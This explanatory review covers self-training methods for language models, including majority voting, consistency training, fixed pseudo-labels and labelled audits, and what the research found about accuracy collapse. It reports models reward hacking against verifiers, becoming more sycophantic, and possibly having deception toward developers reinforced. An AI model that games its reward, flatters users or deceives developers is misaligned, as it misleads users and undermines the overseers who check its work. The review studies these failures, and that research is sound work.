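If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and sampling more answers cannot lower that risk. Selection cannot raise the risk if η never rises with the score.

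For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 70% of the high-scoring answers and 50% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random answer is then sycophantic 60% of the time. If we choose the highest-scoring of three samples, it comes from the high-scoring half 7/8 of the time, so it is sycophantic 7/8 × 70% + 1/8 × 50%, or 67.5%, of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, the result is 52.5%. If they are equal, selection doesn't change the rate of sycophancy.

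In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, too little to explain the large changes in behaviour. Reward hacking fell about as much, or more, when the researchers sampled only one answer and so had nothing to select. The condition could account for some of the smaller effects, because a steady 10-point rise in η would add about 2.5 points with three samples. But it doesn't apply to self-refinement or self-rewarding, which don't choose among samples. These two methods increased sycophancy by an average of 7.8 and 6.0 points, more than the other three methods that generate training answers.

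Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training answers as a whole, though they acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal explanation. Even without selection, the training answers can differ from what the model normally writes, for instance because greedy decoding leaves out its less likely responses.

### Training on unselected answers

As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on one greedy answer per prompt, without scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so training on a model's own unselected answers was enough to make both less common. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, although it fell in only 30% of runs.

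This suggests that something in the consistency methods increases sycophancy. However, most of those methods also sampled at a higher temperature than the control, and Africa and Mani could not fully separate the two effects. Multi-view consistency avoids this problem because, like the control, it uses greedy answers. It differs from the control mainly in discarding answers that change meaning in both of the other formats, yet it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did. The stable-habit explanation predicts this, since a habit that persists across formats also passes the filter. But the evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.042 and this was one of several comparisons.

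When a separate reward model, rather than the model itself, chose the training answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

### Why the studies disagree about sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy, but Africa and Mani found that they tended to increase it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models whose answers to plain prompts were mostly not sycophantic, so training extended that behaviour to the hinted prompts. Africa and Mani used models that they had already made sycophantic, so the answers that training made consistent were often sycophantic.

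This is probably the main reason, but it doesn't fully explain the BCT and ACT results. In Africa and Mani's example of a sycophancy pair, the plain prompt is just a request for a greatest common divisor, with no answer from the user for the model to agree with. Damage to the models may also have contributed. One table in the paper gives MMLU scores of 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Guessing would give 25%. The paper's capability figures are inconsistent, so these scores may be wrong. If they are right, a loss of ability could also partly explain the large reductions in reward hacking. In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, MMLU scores changed by less than three points.

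*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Africa, found that consistency training reduced sycophancy in models already trained to follow instructions. It also found that training against one problem can worsen another if fixing them requires opposite behaviour. For example, a model that learned to stay calm and keep helping when a user repeatedly rejected its answers became more willing to help with harmful requests.

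### How far the results apply

Faults that arise in ordinary training may be more stable or less stable than the ones Africa and Mani created artificially. Language models did much of the grading, so some of the measured changes may be grading errors.

The increase in sycophancy may also be specific to certain models. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version. Africa and Mani credit training on human preferences with preventing the increase. But the average across all five smaller models was only 4.2 points, so Llama's base version accounts for nearly all of the increase. The other models, which seem to include base versions of Gemma and Mistral, barely changed on average. Preference training may therefore not be why the instruction-trained Llama was unaffected.

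Results for the largest models are even less certain, because each combination of model, fault and method had only one run. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, and emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit scoring flaws more coherently, which would make erratic behaviour stable, but they did not test this directly.

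They also did not test deception. They expect that a model deceiving its developers in pursuit of a goal would do so coherently. If their explanation is right, consistency training could reinforce the deception.

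## What outside checks and other safeguards achieve

A safeguard can reliably correct a wrong majority only if it brings in information that the model's own preferences don't contain. Suppose a model always overlooks the special price for under-fives in the cinema question. It would still learn to answer 42 if a developer trained it more slowly, on fewer questions or with more votes. Checking the answer against the price list would expose the mistake. Many safeguards that researchers have tested only slow sharpening or limit how far it spreads, though this can preserve early gains that a longer run would destroy.

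### Slowing sharpening

He and colleagues added a KL penalty (β = 0.005) to majority-vote training, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Accuracy improved slightly early on, but training became more erratic, which they attribute to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. With the confidence rewards, the penalty prevented collapse only for self-certainty, which was already one of the two most stable rewards. A much stronger penalty would limit sharpening on every question, including those where the leading answer is right.

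Other settings made more difference. With a mini-batch size of 1, the model collapsed within 20 steps. He and colleagues explain that such small updates change the model before it has finished learning from a batch of solutions, so the remaining rewards are out of date. The model also collapsed within 180 steps when 32 solutions voted and within 220 when 16 did, but training stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. This doesn't fit easily with Ding's theory of shared biases, in which larger votes narrow the range of confidence where a bias can grow. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the theory predicts whether a bias eventually takes over and the experiment measured how soon accuracy fell, but the theory is a poor guide to choosing how many solutions should vote.

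Training on few questions prevents collapse, probably because the model settles on its answers before a shared bias can grow. In a comparison by He and colleagues, models trained for one pass through one of four collections of mathematics problems. The two largest collections, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, led to clear reward hacking, while those with 8,000 and 17,000 did not. A pass through a larger collection also takes more steps, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more questions from that of longer training. Training on a small set also doesn't correct wrong majority answers, as the earlier run on 32 problems with wrong majorities showed.

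Early stopping ends the run before accuracy falls, without changing how the model is updated. Knowing when to stop is hard because the time before collapse varies widely between models. The reward keeps rising after accuracy peaks, so a developer needs labelled questions to find the peak.

A bonus can reward the model for varying its answers across a batch of different questions. Ding calculated that a weight of at most 1/2 is enough to stop a drift towards one answer, but in the small Transformer another shared bias then took over. The bonus can also reduce accuracy when the right answers are unevenly spread. If 95% of the files in a security check are harmless, for example, pushing the model towards an even split would make it mislabel more of them.

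### Pseudo-labels fixed before training

Shafayat and colleagues stabilised their training runs by storing the pseudo-labels before training. But stored labels can't improve as the model does, and Wilson and colleagues found that they move the model towards correct answers less strongly than fresh labels do.

Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, used fixed labels to train a model that answers questions by generating videos. To solve a maze, for example, it generates a video of an agent moving from the start to the goal. They sampled ten videos per question, extracted the answers and kept an answer as the label if enough videos agreed on it, typically nine of the ten. They fine-tuned the model on these labels, used the improved model to produce new ones, and kept those fixed throughout reinforcement learning. They feared that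 if the labels changed during this stage, the model would learn to agree on something useless, such as marking nothing when asked to colour in an object.

The table shows the quality of single videos after each stage. The score for colouring in an object measures how well the coloured area overlaps the correct area, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
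|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object, or reporting that it is absent | 48.4% | 78.2% | 99.1% |
| Solving a maze without breaking the rules | 59.1% | 66.1% | 95.6% |
| Colouring in a described object | 0.402 | 0.473 | 0.582 |

Training with a reward based on true answers reached 98.9% accuracy on the mazes, only about three points more than training on agreement. Single videos from the model trained on agreement were also right more often than a vote among ten videos from the original model, which was right on 82.2% of the mazes. In a separate test on small mazes, fine-tuning on randomly chosen videos raised accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.7%, while fine-tuning on the agreed answers raised it to 84.0%. So the agreement supplied useful information in that test, but this is hard to establish for some of the gains in mathematics.

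Fixed labels keep whatever mistakes the vote made. In the colouring task, only 64.6% of the pixels that all ten videos coloured belonged to the right object. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't reveal errors that all the videos share. Their main experiments don't compare fixed labels with fresh votes, so they don't show how much fixing the labels contributed.

### Better use of the votes

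Some methods are designed to select better pseudo-labels from the model's own answers. In one of them, Co-Reward, the model also answers a reworded version of each question. In He and colleagues' formulation, a solution gets one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded one. Suppose a rewording of the cinema question puts the special price first, and most answers to it are 40. The original majority answer, 42, and the right answer, 40, then get one point each, so the reward no longer favours 42. But if the model overlooks the special price in both versions, 42 gets two points.

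Du and colleagues warn that a rewording can change the meaning of a question, with severe consequences for training. Their own method, Dual Consensus, keeps the wording and temporarily changes the model instead:

1. The model answers the question 16 times.
2. A copy of the model takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less probable.
3. The altered copy also answers 16 times.
4. A program chooses the answer with the highest value of 2pq/(p + q), where p and q are the answer's shares in the two sets.

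The formula is the harmonic mean of an answer's shares in the two sets, which is low if either share is low and zero if the answer is missing from one set. Suppose 42 makes up five-eighths of the original answers and 40 makes up a quarter. If the altered copy gives 42 one-eighth of the time and 40 half the time, 42 scores 0.21 and 40 scores 0.33, so 40 becomes the label. If the copy still gives 42 half the time and 40 a quarter of the time, 42 scores 0.56 and 40 scores 0.25, so 42 becomes the label. The method therefore corrects a wrong majority only when the temporary change makes that answer much less common.

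Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight tests.

| Model | Untrained | Plain voting | Reworded questions | Dual Consensus | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.3 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

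Rewording helped the Llama model but made almost no difference to the Qwen models. The rewordings came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, so this version of the method had outside help. Dual Consensus outperformed plain voting by 3.6 points on the Llama model and by one point or less on the others.

The two-stage vote explains only part of that improvement. On five of the tests, the full method averaged 56.3% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and plain voting averaged 55.5%. When Du and colleagues chose labels by the original model's majority instead but kept the rest of the method, the average fell only to 56.0%. Two other parts of the method mattered more. It gives half a point to answers that match the original majority, and it trains on the altered copy's answers only when the model's recent answers have mostly agreed. Training on those answers at all times lowered the average to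 53.4%, below plain voting.

DistriTTRL, by Yang and colleagues, uses the model's confidence to filter the votes. It sorts solutions into high-confidence and low-confidence groups, treats the most common answer in the low-confidence group as probably wrong, and removes that answer before counting votes in the high-confidence group. It also applies the penalty mentioned earlier to questions with very few different answers. With 32 solutions per question, that means three or fewer different answers, whether or not the majority is right. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method averaged 53.8% on three sets of problems, about two points more than plain voting. Ni and colleagues mention a related method, SCRL, which selects pseudo-labels by consensus and uses entropy to decide when to treat other answers as wrong.

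These methods can choose the right answer only while the model still produces it. An answer with a probability of 10% has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples. If training lowers its probability to 1%, that chance falls to 28%. The other 72% of the time, no way of counting the votes can select it. Without labels, a developer wouldn't know that the lost answer was the right one.

### Checks that add information

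The result of running a program or checking a proof doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. Checking is also often much easier than solving, as He and colleagues point out. In one system, the model has to find a formula that solves an integration problem, which can be hard, while a program tests the formula numerically at several points. He and colleagues argue that such checks stay reliable as the model improves, because a compiler doesn't become less accurate when the code gets more sophisticated.

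But a check covers only what it was built to test. In the cinema example, a program can confirm that three adult tickets and one half-price ticket cost £42, but not that the child should pay half price. Letting the model run code while it prepares its votes has the same limitation. It would remove arithmetic errors, but solutions that overlook the special price would still agree on £42, perhaps more often than before.

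Text from outside the model can also supply a reward. RPT, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token in such text. The model can't change the text by agreeing with itself, so the reward provides new information. But the reward measures agreement with what somebody wrote, which may be false.

Votes from other models add information if those models make different mistakes, but their mistakes partly overlap. How the votes are combined also matters. In RLCCF, another method in the survey by He and colleagues, each model's votes count in proportion to the size of that model's own majority. Suppose one model answers 42 all eight times, while two others each answer 40 five times and give scattered answers the other three times. By a simple count, 40 wins by ten votes to eight. With the weights, 42 wins by 64 (8 × 8) to 50 (2 × 5 × 5). A model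 that training has already pushed towards repeating a wrong answer can therefore outvote two less consistent models that are right.

Outside information has to be accurate as well as independent, because a poor outside judge can do worse than the model's own vote. Ni and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, choose the best of each set of ten videos. Its choices solved 53.3% of the mazes, compared with 59.1% for a single video and 82.2% for the vote.

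True answers to a small sample of questions are the most direct source of new information. A developer can include them in training, as Arazo and colleagues did with images, or hold them back to measure accuracy. Using the same questions for both would inflate the measured accuracy, because the model could memorise the answers.

### Arithmetic puzzles that the model marks itself

He and colleagues tested whether a model could replace an external check when checking is easy. They used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. In their *self-verification* method, the model proposes an expression and then judges, in response to a second prompt, whether that expression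 is correct.

The paper is ambiguous about which result served as the reward, but it was most likely the model's own verdict, with the scoring program used to measure how accurate that verdict was. The paper states that a scoring program determined whether expressions reached the target, which could mean that the program supplied the reward. But it lists training on the true reward as a separate condition, and it calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". It also reports that the reward became less accurate around step 200 as the model tried to exploit the verifier, which would not have happened if the reward had come from a program that scored every expression correctly.

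On this reading, self-verification is an internal reward, although He and colleagues present it as external. It still worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. Both models reached higher accuracy on the test puzzles, and the true reward kept rising. The accuracy of the verdicts recovered after the dip and stayed above 50%. That is a low standard, since a verifier that approved everything would be right half the time if half the expressions were correct. But the rise in the true reward suggests the verdicts contained useful information.

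The results also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy, higher than the base model's final accuracy, and rose to more than 80%. It learned with either of two verification prompts, while the base model learned with only one.

The experiment shows that a model's judgement can be a useful reward when checking requires only simple arithmetic. But a short program could check these puzzles exactly, without the model. Developers would need the model's judgement for problems that no program can check, which may also be harder for the model to check.

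### Missing and incomplete checks

Many tasks have no automatic check. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by AI agents as examples. Several results may be acceptable, and their quality can depend on people's preferences or on consequences that appear much later. Developers can train a grader or write a list of criteria, but the resulting score only approximates what they want, and a model can learn to raise the score without doing the task better.

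A check can also be exact but incomplete. In the maze experiments, the original video model reached the goal in 92.4% of attempts but followed the rules in only 59.1%. When it broke the rules, it usually entered a hole or jumped between non-adjacent squares. After fine-tuning, it reached the goal in 98.3% of attempts but followed the rules in only 66.1%. A reward based only on reaching the goal would have accepted nearly all these attempts and done little to discourage rule-breaking. Code tests have the same weakness, which reward hacking exploits. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the original question.

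### Warning signs that need no labels

A developer can check for collapse by looking for the same final answer to unrelated questions. On competition problems with many possible answers, it is a strong sign of collapse if one answer becomes more and more common. On yes-or-no questions, where repeated answers are expected, the developer also needs to know roughly how often each answer should occur. This check is less useful if training includes a bonus for varied answers, because the bonus can hide the repetition while another bias grows.

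Agreement near 100% is harder to interpret. He et al. trained several Qwen models on about 17,000 problems. The average majority-vote reward reached its maximum by step 180 for the base and instruction-tuned models, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the more stable models, which had extra training in mathematics or on worked examples. When training used only 32 problems, however, the reward approached its maximum while true accuracy stayed high. Near-complete agreement is therefore more worrying on a large set, where the model has seen each question only a few times.

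The developer can use labelled questions kept out of training to check whether accuracy rises with agreement. If both rise, the model is probably improving. If only agreement rises, training is just making the model more certain. The developer can measure agreement precisely on thousands of unlabelled questions of the same kind, so the main uncertainty is in the accuracy estimate.

### What a small audit can detect

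Suppose a developer keeps back 100 labelled questions and the model answers 70 of them correctly. The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09,

or nine percentage points, so the model's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. This audit would easily catch a collapse from 70% to 10%. It could also reveal a gap of 30 points between agreement and accuracy. But it could easily miss a slow decline from 70% to 65%. To reduce the margin to two points, the developer would need about 2,000 questions.

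Asking the same questions at every audit makes it easier to detect a change in accuracy. Suppose that between two audits 10% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, for a net loss of five percentage points. With 100 questions per audit, the margin of error on this change is about 7.5 points if both audits use the same questions and nearly 13 points if each uses new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a developer would need about 470 questions if it reused them, or about 1,400 per audit if it used new ones each time.

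Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If a developer audits a run 20 times, and each audit independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Reusing the same questions makes the results less independent and usually lowers this figure. When an audit shows a small drop, it makes sense to test the same version of the model on more questions before stopping the run.

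The audit questions must also resemble the training questions. If experts can label only the easier questions, accuracy on those may stay steady while the model gets worse on the hard ones.

### Time to collapse as a test of the starting model

The timing of a model's collapse can also help developers choose which model to train. The *Model Collapse Step*, as He and colleagues call it, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, it predicted the gains from training on true answers better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in 256. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven test runs used about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training all the models on true answers.

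A developer needs true answers to find the Model Collapse Step, the point at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. He and colleagues say that it needs none, but this is correct only of the training itself. A sample would be enough, because if the model gets none of 300 randomly chosen questions right, its accuracy is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A developer could instead record when agreement reaches its maximum, but He and colleagues did not test whether that predicts later gains equally well.

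Comparisons between models of different sizes need care. He and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model stayed stable much longer than the 4-billion-parameter one, and that a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8-billion-parameter version. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the reward. A larger model could therefore collapse sooner when trained on its own votes and still learn more when trained on true answers.
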